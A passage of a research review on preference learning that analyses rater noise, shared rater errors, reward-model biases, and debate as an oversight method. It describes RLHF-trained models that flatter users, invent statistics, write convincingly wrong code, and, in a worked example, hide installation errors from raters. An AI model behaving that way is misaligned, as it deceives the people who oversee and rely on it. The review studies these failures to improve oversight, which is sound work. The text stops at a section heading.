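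Redundancy in the data probably helps too. Reversing 30% of labels leaves 0.4² = 16% of the information. Shen and colleagues found that training on 10 to 25% of the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, depending on the model, was enough to reach over 95% of the accuracy reached with the full dataset.

Reversing 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback improved one measure, calibration error, which fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The drop is little evidence in favour of noise, because a reward model that predicted 50% for every pair would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which response is better.

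Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test on HH-RLHF with two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and reversed up to 50% of the labels, at which point they are coin flips. In the smaller model, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, 4.5 points with 30%, and 17.4 points with 50%, which brought it down to chance. The average margin shrank much sooner, halving at about 16% reversed labels in the smaller model and about 33% in the larger one. At 50%, margins centred on zero. The share of confident correct predictions dropped from 39% to almost nothing, and confident wrong predictions did not become more common.

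In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used labels that also record the strength of a preference, on a seven-point scale from much worse to much better. They replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random points on the scale, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and tested it on two benchmarks of clean comparisons. On average, random replacement reverses three in seven of the labels that expressed a preference and turns one in seven into a tie. The second column below follows from these rates.

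| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | about 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | about 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | about 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | about 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on both benchmarks, so the scores in the last row are what a model that learned nothing would get. Scores drop most when random labels replace the last quarter of real ones. When all the training labels were random, the model's fit to them barely improved over five passes, so a reward model may memorise coin flips but doesn't always.

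With half the labels replaced, RewardBench accuracy fell by 2 points on safety, 5 on ordinary chat, 9 on difficult chat and 18 on reasoning. This fits the idea that hard distinctions need clean labels most, but the reasoning score rose again when 75% of labels were replaced, so differences between single runs may account for part of the pattern. Afsharrad and colleagues also found that moving every label one step along the scale did no harm. This is a mild test, because one step can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it.

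Training against a reward model can change a policy's behavior even when the margins between scores are near zero. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The picks of the reward model trained on coin flips were no better than random ones, according to the reward model trained on the original labels. But the scores the coin-flip model gave its picks rose with the number of candidates, because picking the highest score depends only on the order of the scores, not on how close they are.

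Some training algorithms also discard the size of the margin. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by the spread of the scores. If every score in the group shrinks tenfold, the updates stay practically the same. Small leftover differences between responses would then affect training as much as large ones.

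What remains after training on coin flips need not be random. In Wu's smaller model, the scores partly followed response length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Wu describes this as a growing reliance on length, but the evidence is mixed, since the ordinary correlation was 0.15 after coin flips and 0.16 with the original labels. It is safer to conclude that coin flips do nothing to remove a preference for length that the reward model already has.

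### Errors concentrated on hard pairs

These experiments spread errors evenly over the data, but raters make more errors on hard pairs. Pan and colleagues note that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. This difference greatly affects what the reward model can learn.

Two datasets can both have 10% wrong labels but teach a reward model different things. If raters are right 90% of the time on every pair, the best margin is 2.20 in favor of the better response on every pair, and more labels bring the reward model closer to it. If raters are always right on 80% of pairs and guess on the other 20%, the reward model learns the easy pairs perfectly but learns to score both responses in each hard pair equally, however many labels the developers collect. Accuracy on held-out labels from the same raters can't distinguish the two cases, because the highest measurable accuracy is 90%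 in both. In the second dataset, the test labels for the hard pairs are also coin flips.

A reward model that tolerates 30% random reversals might therefore not tolerate guessed labels concentrated in a hard fifth of the data. When reversals are spread evenly, reliable labels on similar pairs outweigh the bad ones, but hard pairs may have no reliable labels.

Some researchers have tried patterns of label error that are more realistic than uniform noise. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trains on labels that record which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference, and makes reversals more likely when the two preferences are close in strength. This leaves out pairs like the calendar programs, which are hard to compare despite a large gap in quality. The pattern of errors can also change which method works best. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a method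 that models noise explicitly did worse than ordinary DPO once reversals depended on response length and reached 20%.

Wu compared errors on easy and hard pairs by reversing either the 30% of labels with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the small-margin labels reduced the average margin to nearly zero, and the smaller reward model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the large-margin labels changed 23%, and reversing 30% at random changed 20%, so the location of errors matters. But Wu reversed every label in each selected group, which trains the reward model to prefer the worse response. Raters who guess would get only half of those labels wrong, and the reward model would learn to score the two responses equally. Reversal is closer to what happens when raters all make the same mistake. Neither Wu nor Shen and colleagues ran a direct test, which would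 randomise the labels on hard pairs alone and then check the reward model on those pairs against gold labels.

### Disputed pairs and majority votes

If reward models learned the best margin for each pair, they would score two responses equally when raters split evenly between them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets with several labels per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five each. Setting aside pairs on which raters had only slight preferences, they disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

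Zhang and colleagues trained one set of reward models on the majority verdict for each pair and another on every individual label. The table shows the average predicted probability that a rater would prefer the response the model scored higher. It can't be lower than 0.5, which corresponds to a margin of zero between the two scores.

| Dataset and training labels | Pairs on which raters agreed | Pairs on which they disagreed | Pairs that most raters called a tie |
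|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority verdicts | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| MultiPref, all labels | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| HelpSteer2, majority verdicts | 0.751 | 0.722 | 0.673 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 0.718 | 0.678 | 0.631 |

The reward model trained on MultiPref's majority verdicts was slightly more confident on disputed pairs than on agreed ones. Training on all labels lowered its confidence, as the derivation predicts, but by about the same amount on both kinds of pair, when the drop should have been mainly on disputed pairs. On HelpSteer2, the model was slightly less confident on disputed pairs than on agreed ones, as expected, under both kinds of label.

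The reward models were less confident on ties, so they could give two responses similar scores. The likely explanation is that they did not identify which new pairs people would dispute. When raters split on a training pair, the reward model's margin shrinks on every pair it treats as similar, including any on which raters agree. Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response and trains on all the labels. Its ability to separate disputed from agreed pairs was 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the responses do contain some clues about whether raters will disagree.

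Over 75% of these disputes involved matters of taste, such as length, complexity or how to read a vague prompt. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The results show how reward models handle split votes but not how they handle raters who are at chance on a factual question, although the loss treats the two cases alike.

A majority vote discards the split between raters before training starts. If five raters all prefer A on one pair and divide three to two for A on another, both pairs get a single label for A. If the training data includes all five labels, the second pair has an observed share of 60% and a best-fitting margin of 0.41. With only the majority label, the observed share is 100%, and nothing in the data for that pair limits the margin.

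Voting makes labels more accurate when raters beat chance, but if all five are guessing, the majority is another coin flip that looks like a consensus in the data. Voting also loses some information when raters are barely above chance. By the (2a − 1)² rule, five separate labels at 55% accuracy carry 0.05 units of information, while their majority, at 59% accuracy, carries about 0.035.

Dataset builders often haven't kept every rater's label, though doing so takes little effort. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier public preference datasets either used one rater per pair or merged several raters' labels into one. The original HelpSteer2 release also left out the pairs on which raters disagreed most.

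### Coin flips and wrong answer keys

Bad labels have looked more destructive in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the policy's answers against an answer key and there is no reward model. Some earlier papers reported that policies improved almost as much with wrong answer keys as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers behind one such result were correct. After they removed these, training on wrong answers left a mathematics model 8 to 10% less accurate than training on clean ones. Training on random numbers as answers made the model worse than it had been before training.

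Theory suggests that unreliable checking need not be so harmful. Rad and colleagues analyse a checker that makes a fresh, independent mistake each time it scores an answer. The effect on learning depends on the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the checker is equally accurate on both, this difference is again 2a − 1. When the difference is above zero, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result. At zero, the policy doesn't move in any systematic direction, and below zero it gets worse. Their experiments on Python tasks showed the same turning point.

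The two results are compatible because a wrong answer key produces the same error every time its question is used. The checker always rejects the correct answer and rewards one particular wrong answer, so it is worse than chance on that question. Zhu and Kang similarly argue that real errors depend on the question. With half of the keys wrong, the correction methods they tried still ended more than 3 points below clean training on one benchmark. A coin-flip preference label also stays fixed once a rater has given it, but half of such labels are right, and the reward model averages over similar pairs before the policy trains on its scores.

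## What a model learns when raters share the same error

Suppose raters compare two calendar programs, one of which loses a booking. None of them can find the error, and they tend to prefer the program with the more confident explanation. If confidence is unrelated to whether a program works, they are right half the time, as they would be if they guessed at random. But their labels teach the reward model to favour confident explanations, which random guesses would not do.

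### A worked example with two features

In every pair, one response is correct and the other is wrong. The more persuasive response is equally likely to be the correct one or the wrong one. On easy pairs, raters pick the correct response 90% of the time, however persuasive it is. On hard pairs, they can't tell which response is correct, and they pick the more persuasive one 70% of the time. Their accuracy on hard pairs is therefore 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50%.

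Let half of the pairs be hard, and give the reward model one weight for each feature:

r = w_c × correct + w_p × persuasive

Each feature is 1 for the response that has it and 0 for the other. The correct response's margin is therefore w_c + w_p when it is also more persuasive, and w_c − w_p when it isn't. The best margin is again log(p / (1 − p)), where p is now the share of raters who pick the correct response.

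| Correct response is | Picked on easy pairs | Picked on hard pairs | Picked overall | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more persuasive | 90% | 70% | 80% | 1.39 |
| less persuasive | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.41 |

Solving w_c + w_p = 1.39 and w_c − w_p = 0.41 gives weights of about 0.90 for correctness and 0.49 for persuasiveness. If the raters had guessed at random on the hard pairs, they would have been just as accurate, but the weights would have been 0.85 for correctness and zero for persuasiveness. The shared error therefore barely changes the weight on correctness but adds a positive weight on persuasiveness. The reward model applies that weight everywhere, including on easy pairs, where persuasiveness had no effect on the raters.

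This reward model scores the correct response higher in every pair because 0.90 is more than 0.49. Its accuracy against gold labels is therefore 100%, although the raters who trained it were right only 70% of the time. But when persuasiveness varies by degree, a wrong response outscores a correct one once its lead in persuasiveness reaches 1.83 times the gap in the training pairs. Training a policy against the score rewards such responses.

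The weights depend heavily on how many of the pairs are hard:

| Share of hard pairs | Weight for correctness | Weight for persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.42 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 67% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.85 |

Once more than two thirds of the pairs are hard, the reward model scores a wrong but persuasive response above a correct but unpersuasive one, even on easy pairs. More comparisons from the same raters don't correct this, because they only make the estimates of the same weights more precise.

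Collecting more votes per pair makes the shared error worse. If each of nine raters independently picks the persuasive response 70% of the time, their majority picks it 90% of the time. The majority is still right on only half of the hard pairs, but its verdicts now look decisive. When half of the pairs are hard, a reward model trained on these majority labels learns nearly equal weights for correctness (1.57) and persuasiveness (1.38). The tipping point also drops from 67% hard pairs to 55%.

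Rater agreement wouldn't reveal the problem either, because two of these raters agree on hard pairs as often as two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time. A filter that keeps only the pairs on which raters agree would still keep verdicts swayed by persuasiveness.

### If the reward model can recognise hard pairs

So far the reward model has used the same two weights for every pair. A large language model can probably distinguish a three-hundred-line program from a sum, so it may learn different weights for each. If it separates easy and hard pairs perfectly, it learns a weight of 2.20 for correctness and zero for persuasiveness on easy pairs, and zero for correctness and 0.85 for persuasiveness on hard ones.

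Recognising which pairs are hard completely prevents the raters' error on those pairs from affecting the easy ones, but it also means the reward model gives no reward for correctness on hard pairs. The cruder reward model gave 0.90 for correctness there, although no rater had rewarded it on a hard pair, because it had learned the value of correctness from the easy pairs.

This benefit isn't guaranteed, though, because a weight for correctness helps on a hard pair only if the reward model can tell which response is correct. If the model, like the raters, can't find the lost booking, it can score only persuasiveness, whatever it learned from easy pairs.

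### How training strengthens the error

The policy that best satisfies the penalised training objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(r / β), where r is the response's reward and β is the penalty strength, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With a β of 0.25 and reward weights of 0.90 for correctness and 0.49 for persuasiveness, training multiplies the odds of a correct response by 36 and the odds of a persuasive one by 7.1.

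If the starting model's responses to a hard prompt are correct 1% of the time and, independently, persuasive half the time, then after training they are correct 27% of the time and persuasive 88% of the time. If the reward model has instead learned separate weights for hard prompts, the responses become persuasive 97% of the time and stay correct 1% of the time. These figures assume that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model can recognise a correct response, so real gains in correctness would usually be smaller.

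Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general version of this effect. Take any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, and let p be the share of the starting model's responses that show it. Training changes that share by

p (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) over responses that show the behaviour, m₀ is the average over those that don't, and Z is the average over all responses. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always or almost never shows the behaviour, so training changes little in a model that already gives the right answer almost every time. Because the exponential magnifies high scores, a few wrong responses with very high scores can raise m₁ above m₀ even if wrong responses score lower on average.

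Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. A model can learn it only from comparisons between a response that agrees with the false belief and one that corrects it. For each such comparison, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, then average these values. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters, a positive average means that agreeing responses get a higher mean score than correcting ones, and light training will increase sycophancy.

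A reward model can learn to prefer correction even when raters favour agreement most of the time. Suppose 60% of raters favour agreement on nine comparisons out of ten, and only 1% do on the tenth. The agreeing response then receives 54% of all choices, but the average log-odds of choosing it is −0.09, so the reward model learns a slight preference for correction. A few comparisons on which nearly all raters see the error can outweigh many on which a small majority misses it.

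Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. An agreeing response may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. They cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness. Alternatively, the rater may hold the same mistaken belief as the user. That should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses between the responses, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than using separate raters. They didn't test this, but doing so would be easy, and it matters because products often collect feedback from the user who asked the question.

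To measure how often reward models favor sycophantic answers, researchers took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Sampling more responses per prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others.

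So the score predicts the direction of the drift fairly well. It is weaker evidence about raters, because Shapira and colleagues measured trained reward models, not the labels used to train them. A reward model can favour an endorsing response because raters did, or because it hasn't learned the relevant fact. The endorsing responses also came from a model instructed to endorse, so they may differ from the mistakes a policy would make without that instruction.

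Sycophancy has also appeared in a deployed product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Users can usually recognise flattery, which may be why OpenAI caught the problem, but they are less likely to notice a persuasive error in a long program.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible. The penalty applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong, so someone has to identify those prompts. This is easy for factual questions with an answer key, but on the hardest comparisons raters can't tell whether the user is wrong.

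### Length, formatting and other surface features

Agreement is one of several features that raise scores without making a response better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested structure, length, jargon, vagueness and flattery using pairs of responses built to isolate one feature at a time. Reward models and language models used as evaluators chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases across all the features, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness.

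These reward models therefore exaggerate human preferences or depart from them. Some exaggeration is unavoidable when someone picks the higher-scoring response, because this ignores the size of the margin. If raters prefer structured responses 60% of the time, a reward model that learned this perfectly would still score the structured response higher in every otherwise equal pair.

Comparing reward models with human majorities also misses any error the two share. The 39.4% therefore measures how far these models differ from people's choices and excludes the gap between those choices and the truth.

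An audit of preference labels that looks at one feature at a time could miss much of what influences raters' choices. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that single features such as length had weak effects by themselves in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, while combinations of features influenced the result. They gave reward models four extra inputs: length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity between prompt and response. The models' ability to separate chosen from rejected responses rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Simple measurements therefore help predict what raters choose, but not all of those choices are errors, since a rater may have good reason to prefer a less toxic response or a justified refusal.

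### Suppressing one feature can strengthen another

If developers know that a reward model overvalues length, they can subtract a length penalty from its scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter language model against a public reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in a response, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

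| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but they also became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the rate at which the model gave way to users stayed the same. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

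Lamparth and colleagues describe this as pressure moving from one feature to another. The arithmetic of training implies that this happens only between features that are correlated in the starting model's responses. If length and confidence were independent, removing the reward for one would not affect the other, because each feature's odds would depend only on its own weight. They are correlated because expressing doubt takes words. A policy that has to be brief drops its hedges, and reward models tend to score the result as more confident.

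Lamparth and colleagues also found a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight models. The responses were to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although the training experiment found no such effect.

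Another possible explanation for the fall in accuracy is that short responses leave the model less room to work through a problem before giving its final answer. That would also explain why multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Under either explanation, someone who checked only whether length still predicted the score would have called the penalty a success.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this limitation applies to any fixed test set, even one that includes the true quality of every response. Scores can be the same whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another feature, or removed something useful, because the outcome depends on responses the policy later produces, which aren't in the test set. They recommend training a policy, or at least picking the best-scoring of several samples, and then measuring quality together with several features that the correction did not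 target. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough of this evidence to certify success, and for five, true quality fell in at least one setting.

A reward model can learn to separate useful features from misleading ones without anyone naming each bias. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the model's internal representation of a response into two parts and compute the score from only one. A second network tries to predict raters' choices from the other part, and training adjusts the representation until the network can't. The paper reports better reward models and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy on mathematics and dialogue tasks.

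Looking for the causes of a label helps exclude features that happen to accompany good responses in the training data but don't influence the raters. When raters share an error, however, the misleading feature does influence their choice. If they choose a program because it is confident, then confidence is one of the causes of the label, and a method that looks for those causes should keep it. Separating persuasiveness from quality requires comparisons in which the more persuasive response is worse and the rater still chooses the better one.

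### Raters who see only part of what happened

The worked example assumed that raters lean towards persuasive responses. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that a similar problem arises when raters don't have this weakness and reason sensibly about quality, but see only part of what the model did. For example, an assistant may run commands, read web pages and edit files while the rater sees only a summary or a log.

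In their model, s is everything that happened, G(s) is how good it truly was, and o is what the rater sees. The rater has a belief B(s | o), which is the probability they give to each possible course of events after seeing o. They judge what they see by its expected value under that belief:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over every possible s

and prefer o to o′ with probability σ( V(o) − V(o′) ). This is the Bradley-Terry model with apparent value in place of true value. A reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of this kind learns V and not G. If two courses of events look the same to the rater, V is the same for both and the label is a coin flip. If a bad course of events looks better than a good one, the rater makes the wrong choice more often than not, and so does everyone who holds the same belief.

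For any policy, the average gap between apparent and true value (apparent minus true) equals raters' average overestimate minus their average underestimate. The policy that looks best to raters has higher apparent value and lower true value than the truly best policy, unless the two tie on either measure. Its gap is therefore larger, so raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues accordingly prove that training must lead to at least one of these two failures.

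Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy looks better because it makes raters overestimate it more. In one example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can run the installation and hide the error messages. If the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried.

In a made-up example, a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0, and half of all attempts succeed. Running the installation openly is worth 0.5 on average, and hiding the errors is worth 0. But a rater who sees a silent log and gives probability q to a hidden failure, and the rest to not trying, values it at −6q, so hiding errors appears to be worth 3 − 3q. That exceeds 0.5 whenever q is below about 83%, so even a rater who is 75% sure that a failure was hidden will train the assistant to hide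 its errors.

Overjustification occurs when training produces a policy that raters underestimate less but that has lower true value. Here the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so a rater may suspect that the assistant did nothing. The assistant can print a long log instead, but the rater would rather not read it. Say that success is worth 4 and the long log subtracts 1. If a rater who sees no output thinks the chance of success is below 75%, they will value the long log more, and training will produce long logs even though the silent installation was better. In the calendar example, the equivalent is the program with pages of comments explaining obvious code.

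When Lang and colleagues simulated both examples, the assistant switched behaviour where the theory predicted, except in four settings of the second example. They also extend the result to DPO.

Both failures arise in this model because the rater's belief doesn't keep up with the policy. Once an assistant always hides its errors, a silent log always means a failure, and a rater who knew this would mark silent logs down. Lang and colleagues note that apparent and true value would match on average if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly. A cue that was a fair guide to the quality of the starting model's responses can therefore become unreliable during training, because training increases the cue faster than the quality it used to indicate.

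If developers knew each rater's beliefs precisely, they could try to correct for what raters can't see by looking for true values that explain the raters' choices. In four test cases where ordinary training failed to find the best policy, this method found it in three, one of them by luck according to Lang and colleagues. However, the method can't recover differences that never affect a choice. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so feedback on logs can't show which setting people would prefer. Knowing the beliefs also isn't realistic, since nobody can write down what a rater believes about every possible fault in three hundred lines of code.

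The theory deals with raters who are missing information. The same incentives should apply when a rater has fifteen minutes to judge a long program, because a line they have no time to understand is much like one they never saw, even though they have all the information in principle. The theorem doesn't predict how large either failure will be, so finding that out requires experiments with people.

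### Human raters before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could check a model's responses before and after the model's preference training. They used two tasks with gold labels. In QuALITY, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. Several people with no time limit had determined the right answers. In APPS, the model writes a Python program for a difficult problem, and the program is run against an average of 34 automatic tests to check whether it works.

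The starting models had about 7 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues had already trained them on human-written arguments or correct programs. They then trained them further with reinforcement learning against three rewards:

- For question answering, a task-specific reward model imitated earlier human judgements of answers and arguments.
- A general reward model, also for question answering, learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models to their own prompts.
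- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they used simple tests as the reward instead. They chose these because raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between two humans' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

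Thirty-five hired raters, experienced in reading and question answering, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The raters checked responses to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written them.

| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
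|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Rater error | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong responses that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness hardly improved. The last row covers only items that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares how convincing their mistakes were.

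On question answering, preference training removed the raters' small advantage over chance. Their accuracy began at 57 to 59%. After the model was trained against the general reward, it fell to 51.8%, which can't be distinguished from guessing with only 250 questions. After training against the task-specific reward, it fell to 41.5%, probably below chance.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two question-answering settings and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters don't explain the increase. Carelessness doesn't explain it either. Raters used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the question-answering model, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

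Training had changed the models in ways that fit the raters' habits. Both versions invented evidence for wrong answers, but the starting model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical, while the trained model's looked authoritative. In one case the trained model made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model was also less likely than the starting model to argue for one answer and end up defending the other, and its fallacies were harder to spot.

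The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code wrote three to five tests instead, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, whereas the starting model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% but often failed the first test a rater wrote. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

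As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled raters far less often. Flaws in how the reward imitated human judgement in the main experiment therefore seem to have made errors convincing, since reinforcement learning doesn't have that effect with every reward.

### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report problems they found in this experiment's code when they set out to build on it. In question answering, neither reward model received the passage. Their input was the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so they could judge only whether the argument sounded good. The policy received only the start of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages,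 and it judged that about 86 to 88% did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

When the policy can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, the policy can only learn to be more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward setting with a newer base model (Llama 3.1), gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

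They reran only this setting and had no human raters, so they can't tell whether the new model's remaining errors were more convincing. They found less wrong with the programming experiment. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

A version of the critique *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned this, and that a developer would normally treat it as a bug.

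The critique rebuts the claim that ordinary preference training makes models misleading by default. When the reward model could see the passage, it could apparently tell good answers from bad ones well enough that the policy got more reward for correct answers than for answers that only sounded correct. The worked example gives the same result when most pairs are easy to judge.

The flawed setting is more informative than the corrected one about comparisons where nobody can tell which response is better. Its reward model didn't see the passage, which put it in much the same position as a reward model trained by raters who can't find the flaw in a response. The policy trained against it became more convincing without becoming more correct. However, this result comes from one pair of small models from 2023. The raters had three to ten minutes, and they judged one response at a time instead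 of comparing two. Raters with more time or skill might well have caught many of the errors.

Wen and colleagues also trained on whole datasets, without separating the items on which raters performed at chance. The increase in convincing errors could have come from labels on those items, from mistakes spread across all the labels, or from the reward models' own blind spots. To find out, someone would have to train one reward model on all of the raters' comparisons and another on the same comparisons with random labels for the chance-level items. They would then train a policy against each and have people check the responses to hard prompts. If the policy based on the raters' real labels misled people more, the raters' shared errors would be the cause.

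## Whether debate lifts judges above chance

A rater who can't find the lost booking in fifteen minutes could confirm it in one minute if somebody pointed it out. A strong language model might be able to do that, but it could also write a persuasive defence of the flawed program, and the rater has no way to know whether the model is helping or misleading them. Debate is meant to make the help more reliable by having two models argue against each other.

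### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a training method. In its simplest form, two copies of a model each defend one of two answers. They write opening arguments, read each other's, and reply for a fixed number of rounds. The judge, a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks an answer. The winning debater gets the reward, and reinforcement learning makes both debaters better at winning.

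Suppose the second calendar program is the one that loses a booking. Its defender can point to the tidy comments and the correct output on the example in the prompt. The opponent replies with two bookings that both end at three o'clock, and the judge only has to run one test. If the defender objects that the test is unfair, the remaining question is whether a calendar should keep both bookings, which any rater can decide.

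Debate rests on the assumption that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. This is plausible for the flawed program, since one failing input proves the flaw. It is less obvious for the sound program. A debater assigned to attack it can invent a flaw, and disproving that flaw may take longer than inventing it.

When one answer is right and the other wrong, the judge's accuracy is the share of debates that the honest side wins. If judges decide on persuasiveness alone, and the truth is no easier to argue for than a falsehood, that share stays at 50% no matter how skilled the debaters are.

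### Consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary feedback

To see what the opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge can usually ask questions before deciding. The judge's accuracy is then

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (A_right − A_wrong)

where A_right is the share of right answers that the judge approves and A_wrong is the share of wrong ones. An adviser who wins approval 80% of the time on either side leaves the judge at exactly 50%.

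Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, calls consultancy the stand-in for RLHF. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that rewarding an expert for how good an answer looks to a non-expert encourages persuasion, and that persuasiveness tracks quality less closely as the work gets harder to inspect. A policy trained on ratings of programs nobody can check has the same incentive to persuade, which is why consultancy can stand in for RLHF.

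The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary feedback, because a real policy isn't assigned a wrong answer to defend half the time. Some experiments therefore use open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its own answer. Debate is worth the extra resources only if it beats this stronger baseline.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

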